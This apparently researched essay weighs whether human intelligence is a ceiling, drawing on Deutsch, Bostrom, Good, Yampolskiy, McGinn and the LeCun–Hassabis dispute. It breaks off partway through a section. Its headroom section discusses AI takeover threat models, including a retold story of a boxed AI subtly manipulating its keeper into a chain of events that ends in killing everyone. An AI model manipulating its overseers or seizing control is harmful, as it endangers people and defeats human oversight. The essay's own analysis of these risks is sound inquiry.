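# Is Human Intelligence a Ceiling? Arguments For and Against a Qualitatively Superior Mind

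## What does it mean to call human intelligence a ceiling?

Calling human intelligence a ceiling means that no possible mind could be better than ours in kind. A machine might calculate faster, remember more and never tire, but on this view a patient and well-taught person could have any thought it had. The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of this idea, in which people can understand anything that any mind could understand. In a starker version, machines would stop improving once they matched us. *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on artificial intelligence (AI) in legal reasoning, mentions people who hold that nothing feasible lies beyond human intellectual capacity, which would make human intelligence "the capstone limit". Opponents see nothing special about where our species falls on the scale of possible minds.

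The two sides easily talk past each other. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025). Hassabis wrote that a system built like the brain can in theory learn anything that a computer could compute, "given enough time and memory (and data)". He granted that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, with finite memory and limited time for each move, may not play perfectly, but he was impressed that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess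 at all.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun was talking about performance, which is how well, how fast and with what resources a mind does a given task in practice. Hassabis was talking about something closer to a mind's range of understanding, the set of ideas it could grasp given enough time, memory and teaching. A mind can perform badly at a task within its range. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, approvingly quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks to which the human intellect is not adapted. Hardly anyone can do this in their head, but anyone who learned long multiplication can do it on paper.

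Yampolskiy also quotes an example from LeCun in which a surgeon cuts the nerve fibres that run from each eye to the brain, about a million per eye, and inserts a device that reconnects them in a fixed but random order. LeCun is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation took place in infancy. He is probably right, and the case shows how specialised the visual system is. But because the order is fixed, somebody with a record of the signals and a list of which fibre went where could slowly redraw the picture dot by dot.

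### Ultraintelligence and superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Most later definitions derive from this one. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

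Good's definition requires the machine to outperform clever people at what they do, but not to have any thought that they could never have. He also seems to have regarded the line between insight and drudgery as movable. He remarked that much of the imagination in chess comes down to routine, and that an idea that takes real imagination for an amateur is routine for a master. He did not treat the human level as a natural stopping place either. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary intellect, he thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He did not derive the factor of two, so it is best read as a guess.

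The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms of the recent debate, similarly defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He divides it into three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reproduces his definitions of them.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom notes that neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion, or ten million times faster. A human mind sped up by that factor would do a year of thinking in about three seconds. That figure is not a forecast, since, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out, clock speed alone does not measure what a processor can do, and the brain does far more of its work in parallel. A collective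 superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and academic fields resemble it but are far weaker. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

Only quality superintelligence conflicts with the ceiling view as Deutsch would state it. Someone can believe in the ceiling and still expect machines that think a million times faster than we do and work in teams of billions. But the definition of quality superintelligence is the least informative, because "qualitatively smarter" is the phrase that needs explaining. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the gap between a quality superintelligence and us to the gap between us and other animals, or between people with some mental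 capacity and people who lack it. Such a superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do "in practice".

People may fail at a task "in practice" because it would take them ten thousand years, or because no amount of time would be enough. The guide's wording covers both cases, so a machine that merely saved us the ten thousand years would count as a quality superintelligence, even if all its ideas were within human reach. The existence of quality superintelligence in this loose sense would therefore not refute Deutsch.

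Bostrom adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach even though they differ in what they can do directly. Anyone who accepts this and believes machines could think faster than humans must also accept that those machines could eventually build qualitatively better minds, unless no higher quality of thought is possible.

### Three claims under one name

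The word "ceiling" covers at least three claims, which people often run together:

- (a) **The range claim:** no idea that any mind could understand lies outside the human range of understanding.
- (b) **The performance claim:** human performance is already near the best that any mind could achieve.
- (c) **The maximum claim:** intelligence has some finite maximum.

Intelligence might have a maximum far above the human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, describe a theoretical endpoint for machine intelligence, an ideal agent that real computers can only approximate. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They set the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single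 problem with the technology of 2010. Even that system falls short of the endpoint, and they insist that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

The range claim could be true even if a machine beat us at every task. If a copy of a human mind ran a million times faster, it could have exactly the ideas a person could have, given enough time, so the range claim would still hold. But the copy would win every contest in which speed matters, which includes most of science, war and business. If it also had a larger working memory, it would win many contests in which speed doesn't matter.

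It is harder to imagine people performing near the optimum while being unable to grasp whole areas of thought, but the case is coherent. In a world where everything worth doing depends either on luck or on skills that people have already perfected, beings with concepts closed to us would gain nothing from them. The only real dependence among the three claims is that the performance claim implies that a maximum exists, at least for the tasks in question, because people can't be near the best possible performance unless there is one.

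Yampolskiy's argument mixes claims about performance with claims about range. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and he argues that humans fail this test and so are not the end point in the space of possible minds. To identify what humans cannot learn, he proposes estimating how fast an average person learns a given task, then showing that even a lifespan of 120 years would be too short to learn what a computer learns in seconds. This measures performance, since a skill that takes 121 years to acquire would count as unlearnable even if it contained no idea that a person could not grasp. His examples also concern performance. Software can estimate age, sex and smoking status from images of the retina, and can extract passwords from the sound of typing. These are good evidence that machines find patterns people miss, but they don't show that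 any idea is beyond human understanding.

In another line that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet states the objection to the performance claim more exactly, saying there is "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". Bostrom goes further and suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we were optimally adapted to it. The reasoning is sound. If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, civilisation should have begun soon after they became barely clever enough for it, and barely passing that threshold gives no reason to think a species is near the upper limit of intelligence. But this does not show how high the limit is. It also does not refute the range claim, since a defender can reply that everything becomes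 understandable once a species crosses the threshold our ancestors crossed.

### The universal computer

Hassabis's appeal to "enough time and memory" rests on a 1930s mathematical result about Turing machines, named after the mathematician Alan Turing. A Turing machine works like a clerk with a pencil, an endless strip of paper ruled into squares, and a table of rules. The clerk looks at one square at a time. For each line of the table and each symbol the clerk might see, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which line to go to next. The clerk does not need to know what the calculation is about. Any program on an ordinary computer amounts to a very long job of the same kind.

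Different tables do different jobs, such as adding numbers or sorting names. But a table of rules is itself a string of symbols, so someone can write it on the strip next to the data. Turing showed that one fixed table can read any other table off the strip and follow its rules. A machine with that table is a universal computer, which means it can run any program, given unlimited time and memory. This is why a phone can serve as both a calculator and a chess opponent without anyone rewiring it.

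The need for unlimited memory is easy to overlook, but long calculations produce intermediate results, and a machine with nowhere to store them must halt or overwrite something it will need later. Every real machine and every brain has finite storage, which is why Hassabis described brains as "approximate" Turing machines. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite estimates of 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits for the storage of the whole brain. They also cite the psychologist George Miller's classic finding that people can hold only about seven items in working memory, give or take two, a limit that mental arithmetic reaches almost at once. Paper, libraries and disks provide extra storage, and the range claim normally allows people to use them.

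The standard expectation is that no machine can compute what a Turing machine cannot, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains why. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics underlies every physical system, and a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though the number of steps may grow exponentially, and a person with pen and paper can follow an ordinary computer's instructions by rote. If each of these claims holds, no physical device, however intelligent, can compute something that the person could not also compute eventually. Fox presents this as a well-supported thesis about the physical world, not as a theorem. It leaves open the possibility that a superior machine could compute the same things in fewer steps.

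That leaves open how fast a person can compute and how much they understand. A processor running at two billion cycles a second, with each cycle counted as one step, does in one second what would take a clerk working at one step a second about 63 years without sleep. Two seconds of its work would take him longer than Yampolskiy's 120-year lifespan. The clerk can compute the same things as the processor, but he is too slow to replace it in practice. He can also apply every rule of a program that checks a proof without knowing what the proof is about. Universal computation establishes which symbols he can produce, and Deutsch needs a further argument to show which ideas people can grasp.

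### Headroom

The useful measure for the performance claim is headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best any mind could achieve. The research group AI Impacts illustrates headroom with three games in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023).

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, and no intellect could do better against a competent opponent, so there is no headroom. In chess, the best machine has been stronger than the best human player since 1997, but nobody has worked out perfect play, so the machines' lead gives only a minimum for the headroom. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, because its motion is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. AI Impacts holds that an arbitrarily intelligent machine couldn't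 plan the shot either.

There is therefore little room to outperform people on either very easy or very hard tasks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe tasks so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and tasks so hard that they have a "low ceiling" which even a superintelligence cannot rise above. Their superintelligence may have any amount of computing power and memory as long as it obeys the laws of physics, so its limits also apply to every lesser mind.

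AI Impacts acknowledges that a machine could still outscore people at pinball by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. There is almost no headroom in *predicting* a long run of bounces, but perhaps a fair amount in *playing* the game. A proof that prediction is hopeless therefore does not show that a better player is impossible, so any claim about a ceiling has to specify the task.

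Headroom matters for catastrophic risk because many arguments that an AI could seize control from humanity depend on the assumption that there is plenty of it. Heninger and Johnson observe that this assumption often goes unstated, and they list three reasons to believe it. First, it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans had close to the maximum possible intelligence. Second, machines already outperform us at some tasks. Third, if the world were as predictable as the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace believed in 1814, a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit its regularity in any domain. Heninger and Johnson argue against the third reason.

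According to AI Impacts, a hostile superintelligence might not have much of an advantage over people if they are near the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools, but they would be at a serious disadvantage if they are far below it on many important skills. The range claim does little to reduce that disadvantage, since generals who could understand the enemy's plan only after a century of study would still lose the war.

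Some AI takeover stories require more headroom than exists. In one that AI Impacts retells, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of argument ridiculous, because chaos would make some step in the chain impossible for any predictor to foresee. It also concedes that few people's worry depends on such a story. A more ordinary plan would need an advantage in skills such as persuasion and strategy, and the headroom in each has to be estimated separately.

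## Can people in principle understand everything that can be understood?

Deutsch thinks so. He holds that people already are *universal explainers*, his term for beings that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which Deutsch defines as having every cognitive ability characteristic of people, would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch answered with a short version of his argument. One part is about hardware and the other is about software, and he has much better support for the part about hardware.

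### The hardware half

Deutsch starts from the premise that the brain is a universal computer, but he acknowledges that its speed and memory are limited. Two people who will both be dead in a hundred years can have only so many conversations. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take any brain longer than the age of the universe to solve. Deutsch thinks speed and memory are the only limits hardware imposes, and that people can overcome both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology behind it, to speed up their own thinking.

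A superior mind might instead have special hardware for ideas that we cannot form. Deutsch attributes this view to the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might comprehend something as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies with a thought experiment in which one region of the brain makes love possible and somebody is born without it. Like every other region, it communicates with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and changing levels of chemicals. An artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, so a person with the device could fall in love. Deutsch thinks the same is true of a region for mathematical insight, or of any special hardware the extraterrestrials might have.

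The physical basis for this is what Deutsch calls the universality of computation. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he says that a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate, to any level of detail, everything that the laws of physics require objects to do, given enough time and memory. The philosopher John Searle had dismissed the comparison of minds to programs as the latest in a line of metaphors that earlier included steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that the comparison is not a metaphor, because it follows from known physics. Fox's argument from physics reaches much the same conclusion.

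The hardware argument also applies to apes. Deutsch tells Patel that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by intricately changing its neurons to transfer the program of a human mind. An ape has less memory than a person, but he guesses that it would have enough, since people use only a little of what they know at any one time. So if the hardware argument is sound, the important difference between apes and people must lie in their software, and so must any important difference between people and a superior mind.

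### The software half

According to Deutsch, people can create new explanations and apes cannot. He defines an explanation as an account of why something is so, for example that apples fall because space-time is curved. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people arrive at explanations by guessing and then criticising and testing their guesses, not by extracting them from observations. On this view, even a pupil has to reconstruct a teacher's idea this way and cannot simply copy it. Deutsch interprets Richard Byrne's research on gorillas as showing that apes learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for.

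Deutsch also thinks this ability is all or nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes a "jump to universality", in which a small change to a system suddenly gives it unlimited reach within some domain. A script with one picture for each word needs a new picture whenever somebody coins a word, but an alphabet can already spell words nobody has thought of yet, and no other alphabet could spell more. He believes our ancestors made this kind of jump in their ability to explain things, after which they could in principle understand any subject.

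His essay for the Oxford Martin School offers some indirect evidence that the jump was small. Humans have the ability and chimpanzees lack it, so the information for building it must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He says programmers may need only one more idea to build an AGI. This is a reasonable argument that a small change can have an enormous effect, but it does not show that the change removed *every* limit. A second small change might allow a mind to understand subjects that humans cannot.

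Patel tested the all-or-nothing claim with the example of a cat that wants to get through a door. The cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. It seems to have guessed that the handle would turn and then tested the guess. If so, the cat has a limited form of creativity, and human creativity might also have a limit, though a higher one.

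Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a vast amount of knowledge about how to act in unfamiliar surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit, for example, can steer through a pattern of trees it has never seen. He does not count this as creativity, because another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. But if brains are computers, an exact copy of a person would presumably do the same thing in the same circumstances too, at least if chance plays no part. His better point is that the wolf's knowledge came from evolution, while a person can create knowledge that evolution never supplied. He says that people around a campfire can tell a story about a wolf that almost ate them, whereas animals can only act out such a chase. This is good evidence of a large gap between people and other animals, but we would also expect a large gap if human creativity had a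 high limit.

Someone who accepts the jump may go on to say that an ordinary person is closer to the best possible mind with finite resources than to a honeybee, because the jump lies between the bee and the person and there is no second jump above us. The obvious objection is that an insect's brain may also be a universal computer. The defender can answer that nobody can teach an insect to run arbitrary programs, whereas people can learn to do this and even invented the idea. The comparison is fair as long as it counts only differences of kind. But if the best possible mind were a trillion times faster than us, a person might well be closer to the bee in performance, and it isn't clear how to combine the two kinds of distance on one scale.

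### Expressive power that cannot grow

Psychologists have reached a conclusion like Deutsch's by a different route. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, respond to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody ever learns a new concept. Fodor thought that we learn by forming and testing hypotheses. Suppose an experimenter shows you objects and asks which of them are "daxes", a made-up word that means anything small or red. To test the hypothesis that daxes are the small or red things, you must already be able to think "small or red", so you learn only which concept the word stands for. Fodor concluded that no mind can learn a language more expressive than the one it already thinks in.

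Rule and Piantadosi agree that our expressive power cannot grow, but for a different reason. A limited system can gain power from additions, as a logic with no way of saying "all" does when somebody adds one. But a universal system gains no power this way, because it can already express every computation. If the mind is a computation, then concepts are computations too, and a universal mind can already express every concept that any computing system could have. On this view, a superior mind would have no concepts that ours could not express.

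Even a simple system can be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation if it starts in a suitable state. In Rule 110, for example, a row of black and white squares changes step by step, and eight instructions determine each square's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 is universal, so if the concept of a dachshund is a computation, some pattern of black and white squares expresses it. This makes it easier to believe that brains are universal, but it also shows that universality isn't enough for understanding, since nobody would say that a row of squares understands dachshunds.

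Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal, noting that Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. They add that people learn programming languages and other universal systems, and claim that people who weren't universal provably couldn't use such systems or reason about them. That claim is too strong, because logicians reason about "oracle machines", imaginary devices that answer questions no Turing machine can settle, without being able to answer those questions themselves. A more persuasive argument is that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any program.

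Computability theory can also lead to an almost opposite picture, in which minds above the human level are possible in theory but we cannot build them. Deutsch, by contrast, thinks there are no higher minds to build. The model treats a mind as a system that never stops interacting with the world, and whose hardware and program change in ways that no fixed rule describes. Formally, such a system can do more than a Turing machine, and the possible minds form an infinite hierarchy. But the class of problems that bounds the human level includes some whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power would not get a machine past that level. If Fox is right about physics, no system can do more than a Turing machine, and the levels of the hierarchy above a Turing machine are empty.

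### Brains have finite memory

After his dispute with Hassabis in December 2025, LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately universal computers. Even if brains are, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The paper also says that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

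The sliver is tiny. One example is the set of rules that take the answers to fifty yes-or-no questions and return a yes or a no. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible sets of answers, so writing out one such rule in full takes about 1.1 quadrillion bits, slightly more than the highest estimate of the brain's storage that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite. Almost all of these rules are patternless and have no shorter description, so almost none of them would fit in anybody's head.

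Deutsch can accept all this. A rule with no pattern leaves nothing to explain, and we can only look up its answers. A larger mind could hold a longer table of answers without understanding anything that we don't. A harder case for him is a rule that has a pattern but takes at least ten million pages to state. A person could read the statement but not keep it in mind, while a larger mind might take it in as easily as we take in a short sentence.

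People get around small memories by chunking, which means grouping several ideas under one name. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot directly form a concept that needs six. If it first names two chunks of three symbols each, it can combine the two names. Chunks can also contain other chunks, so with five symbols to a chunk, ten levels of naming cover nearly ten million basic symbols. But a chunk is useful only if one can ignore its contents for a while. An idea in which every part depended on every other part could not be safely divided into chunks. We don't know whether any important truths are like this, and it is hard to see how we would recognise one that was.

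Goldfeder and colleagues also object that a general learner must spread its effort too thinly. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem, and add that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. Hassabis had already granted, as The Decoder reported, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. The energy argument counts against a mind that tries to master everything at once, but a universal explainer only has to be able to learn any one subject when the need arises.

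Patel questioned, on more practical grounds, whether anyone can expand a human brain's memory and speed easily and by any amount. Writing on paper adds memory but is slow. A fast computer can do a calculation for us, but then the thinking happens in the computer, and we may be no closer to understanding the result.

### Following a program is not the same as understanding it

If universality meant only that people can follow rules by rote, as the clerk does, we could infer nothing from it about what people can understand.

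Rule and Piantadosi explicitly claim more than this. They think the mind can analyse computations as well as execute them, and can build any computation into its own workings as a belief, a skill or a way of perceiving. Learning to read is an example. Nobody is born with a part of the brain for reading, and children at first sound out letters by rule, but a practised reader immediately sees what a sentence means. This may not always happen, because if LeCun is right about the patient with scrambled optic nerves, that patient could work out the picture on paper and still never come to *see* it properly.

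Deutsch tries to close this gap with replaceable brain parts. Suppose that understanding some alien theory takes a brain region that humans lack. A person could work through that region's program on paper, but they would only be following its steps, without understanding the theory. If a surgeon fitted a device that runs the program, the person might then understand it. But a device that supplies a missing way of thinking goes beyond the extra time, memory and teaching that the range claim allows. If we allow such devices, we also have to allow Deutsch's surgically altered ape, and then apes have the same range as people. He would plainly reject that conclusion for unaltered apes, since he thinks they cannot create explanations.

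He could answer that the ape needs a new program from outside, while a person can write one. On this view, a human could eventually learn to compute whatever the alien's special region computes through ordinary thinking, as a child learns to read. This answers the objection if true, but it is a claim about human learning and does not follow from the universality of computation.

### Somebody has to write the program

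To discover everything that can be understood, people would have to find the right ideas as well as be able to understand them. An ordinary computer gets its programs from programmers, but Einstein had to come up with general relativity himself.

Rule and Piantadosi have a neat way of measuring this difference. Imagine several word processors, all with full keyboards, so that any of them can produce any text. The first has only the keyboard. To get the text of *The Hobbit* out of it, you have to type the whole book, which they put at about 587,000 bits of information. The second has a button that prints the entire book. The third has nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, and you have to press them in the right order, which takes about 57 bits. The three machines have exactly the same range, but they differ enormously in how much you have to tell them. For any concept *c*, Rule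 and Piantadosi write T(*c*) for the total information needed to specify it and R(*c*) for the information the learner still has to get from outside. They define how far a learner already possesses the concept as

T(*c*) − R(*c*).

The keyboard machine scores close to zero for *The Hobbit*, and the other two score close to the maximum.

Even 57 bits can take a very long time to find by guessing. The nineteen chapters can go in about 120 million billion orders. Someone who tried one order a second, and learned only whether the whole book was right, would need almost four billion years to try them all. Someone who could read the chapters and tell which of any two came first would need at most 171 comparisons. Criticism is so valuable in Deutsch's account for the same reason, because a critic who can say *what* is wrong with a guess removes the need to test countless others. But a critic can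 do this only if the way a theory fails reveals where it is wrong, which neither universality nor a willingness to criticise guarantees.

Two minds with the same range could also differ greatly in how hard they find the same idea. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people may start with a bias against relativity and quantum mechanics, because we naturally think in terms of Newtonian space and time. In that case R(*c*) is larger than T(*c*), and we need more information to learn the theory than to state it. A mind that started with different biases might find relativity obvious. Physicists still arrived at it, which supports Deutsch's view because it shows that people can overcome some very deep assumptions through criticism. But we could not give an example of a bias that nobody has ever escaped, so our successes are a one-sided sample.

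In September 2025, Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, discussed a test that also concerned invention. Altman was at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters and Deutsch joined live from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Altman imagined a future model, GPT-8, that had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, and could tell the story of how it did so. The model would also have to explain why it chose that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch agreed this would convince him. He thinks we recognise people as general intelligences by their stories, because human thinking consists mainly of choosing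 what to care about.

A machine that passed the test would have done something Deutsch considers distinctively human. A machine's failure would be weak evidence against it, because every physicist has so far failed to find a theory of quantum gravity, and Deutsch does not doubt that physicists are universal explainers. The test also could not show that human intelligence is the ceiling. If physicists could follow the machine's solution, that would show only that humans can understand this particular theory, and a machine that could understand more than humans can might also have found it.

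### People differ greatly in what they learn

If all people are universal explainers, it is puzzling that they learn such different amounts. Patel cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which about 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level. He asked whether somebody who struggles to find the expiry date on a driving licence could explain quantum computing and, if not, whether the theory of universal explainers could still be true.

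Deutsch answered that such a person could. He allowed that brain damage can leave somebody below the threshold, but thought that a problem affecting 24 per cent of the population must lie in the software. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want to enough to learn it, and nobody concludes that his brain is incapable. Some of Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak once they were forced to migrate. He thinks people who can't read a driving licence are likewise in a different culture, and would have to learn much else about ours before quantum computing made sense to them.

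Patel found it odd that the same people would choose both low test scores and less demanding jobs. He also cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores, he said, correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as the same people's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that researchers might have overlooked the real cause. Perhaps IQ depends on how adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half, and something about the twins leads both sets of parents to treat them alike without realising it. This is possible, but it requires an undiscovered trait that many different families respond to in the same way. A simpler explanation is that the twins' genes affect how well they think.

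Deutsch can concede this without giving up the range claim. Genes might affect only speed and memory, which he agrees vary. They might also affect a person's starting software, which he says "can be genetic, too" without being immutable. He has never thought that people perform equally well. In the essay for the Oxford Martin School, he says that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. It would count against him if a healthy, determined adult had the best possible teaching for decades and still could not grasp, say, decimal fractions. The survey does not identify such people, because it measures what adults can do now, not what they could do after decades of good teaching.

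The concession about brain damage is a bigger problem for Deutsch. If some people fall below the threshold and others are above it, then somewhere there must be two people with almost identical brains, one of whom can understand only a limited set of ideas while the other can understand everything. In response to Patel, Deutsch said that there isn't much difference between people on either side of the border. He could argue that this is how a jump to universality works, since one small change is supposed to turn a limited mind into a universal one. But then he should expect a sharp break between people who can go on learning indefinitely and people who cannot, and he gave Patel no way of telling which side someone is on.

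## Could another mind have ideas that no human can grasp?

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks another mind could have ideas that no human can grasp. Deutsch sees a single border, with people above it and apes below, but McGinn sees many kinds of mind, each unable to understand some subjects. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys can presumably think about things that rats cannot, but they cannot form the idea of an electron, even though electrons exist. McGinn sees no guarantee that people can form the concepts needed to understand everything real. If another mind could grasp even one true theory that humans never could, the range claim would be false.

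### Cognitive closure

A closed mind might still notice that it was missing something. McGinn imagines a creature that forms ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume thought people do. It could watch water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of atoms, because it has never perceived one. The physical world would always puzzle it, and it might well take boiling for a miracle. McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain why brain activity produces experience, but we cannot form the concept of it.

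McGinn argues by elimination. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain gives us only more facts about matter arranged in space, and he thinks none of those could explain experience. He adds an argument about bats, which navigate by the echoes of their own cries. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces whatever the bat experiences, but he thinks nobody could understand that explanation without knowing what the experience is like. Since people cannot know this, he concludes that they cannot have the theory.

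People may be able to explain an experience they can't have. Someone born blind has never seen red, but can learn how the eye works and predict which colours a sighted person will confuse, so it isn't obvious that they lack an explanation of colour vision. McGinn could answer that their explanation leaves out what red looks like, which is what needed explaining. If so, his argument depends on something peculiar to consciousness and gives no reason to expect cognitive closure in physics or mathematics.

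McGinn credits the general idea to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they are not. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) set out the reasoning behind this view and reject it. Chomsky holds that people have a "science forming faculty", which is part of our biology and therefore has limits like any other part. He calls the existence of such limits a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that natural selection would not have given our ancestors the brainpower to understand the universe if they could spread their genes without it.

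Our ancestors had no use for quantum mechanics, but humans developed it anyway. Human brains can evidently do a great deal that selection never favoured, so we can't conclude that we lack an ability just because it was useless in the Stone Age. Some philosophers argue, conversely, that the world must be intelligible to us because our ancestors survived by understanding it. But survival only required them to understand the parts that provided food or posed a danger.

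Fodor's version of closure does not depend on evolution. He holds that every finite cognitive system has some built-in structure that constrains what it can think, and that the idea of an unbounded mind is incoherent. If he is right, a superintelligence would have blind spots too, though they might differ from ours. But a structure can be fixed without excluding anything in its domain, as Deutsch's example of the alphabet shows. Fodor would have to show that the mind's structure is more like a script with one picture for each word than an alphabet.

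### Apes and toddlers

The comparison with apes probably persuades more people than any of these arguments. Rees thinks some truths may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond an ape. As far as anyone can tell, no amount of time or teaching would help an ape understand quantum mechanics, and apes can't even ask the questions that the theory answers.

How much the comparison proves depends on what separates us from apes. In a 2007 study, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Tests about the physical world included remembering where a reward was, telling a larger quantity from a smaller one, and choosing a suitable tool. Tests about other individuals included following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching someone else use it. The children did about as well as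 the chimpanzees on the physical tests, but succeeded about twice as often as either species of ape on the social tests.

Human experimenters tested all three groups, which may have helped the children on the social tests, so the true gap could be smaller. The result on the physical tests is more surprising, because the children and chimpanzees were about equally good at dealing with objects, yet fifteen years later many of those children could learn physics and none of the chimpanzees could. Much of the later difference must come from what children learn from other people. This somewhat favours Deutsch, because it suggests that apes lack a way of building on one another's ideas rather than a special mental ability for quantum mechanics. People already have culture, so the gap between us and a superior mind might not be like the gap between apes and us.

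The same result also gives some support to Rees. A difference that looks modest in toddlers grows into the difference between a species that builds particle accelerators and one that does not, and another modest difference might have a similarly large effect. The tests cannot settle which reading is right, because they measured performance at one age, when the children were too young to understand subjects such as quantum mechanics.

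Some people cannot recognise faces, and others cannot hear a melody as a melody, though their general intelligence is normal. Bostrom infers that ordinary human abilities depend on specialised circuits as well as on general processing power. There may then be talents that no human has, because the circuits for them never evolved. A system with no more computing power than a brain might have such a talent, and if the talent were as useful as complex language, the system would be far more capable than we are.

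This is a good argument for quality superintelligence in Bostrom's loose sense, which covers anything people cannot do "in practice", but a weaker one against the range claim. People who cannot recognise faces identify their friends by voice, hair and walk, so the missing circuit makes the task slow and awkward but not impossible. Language is the harder case for Deutsch, because nobody seems able to learn algebra without any language. He can reply that language is part of the jump to universality and that there is no second jump. Bostrom cannot name a talent that would prove Deutsch wrong, but if people lack such a talent, we would not expect him to be able to name it.

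### Simpler and more complex machines

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues more formally that minds more complex than ours would understand things we cannot. Computer scientists rank abstract machines by the patterns they can recognise, and he points out that simpler machines cannot recognise some patterns that more complex ones can.

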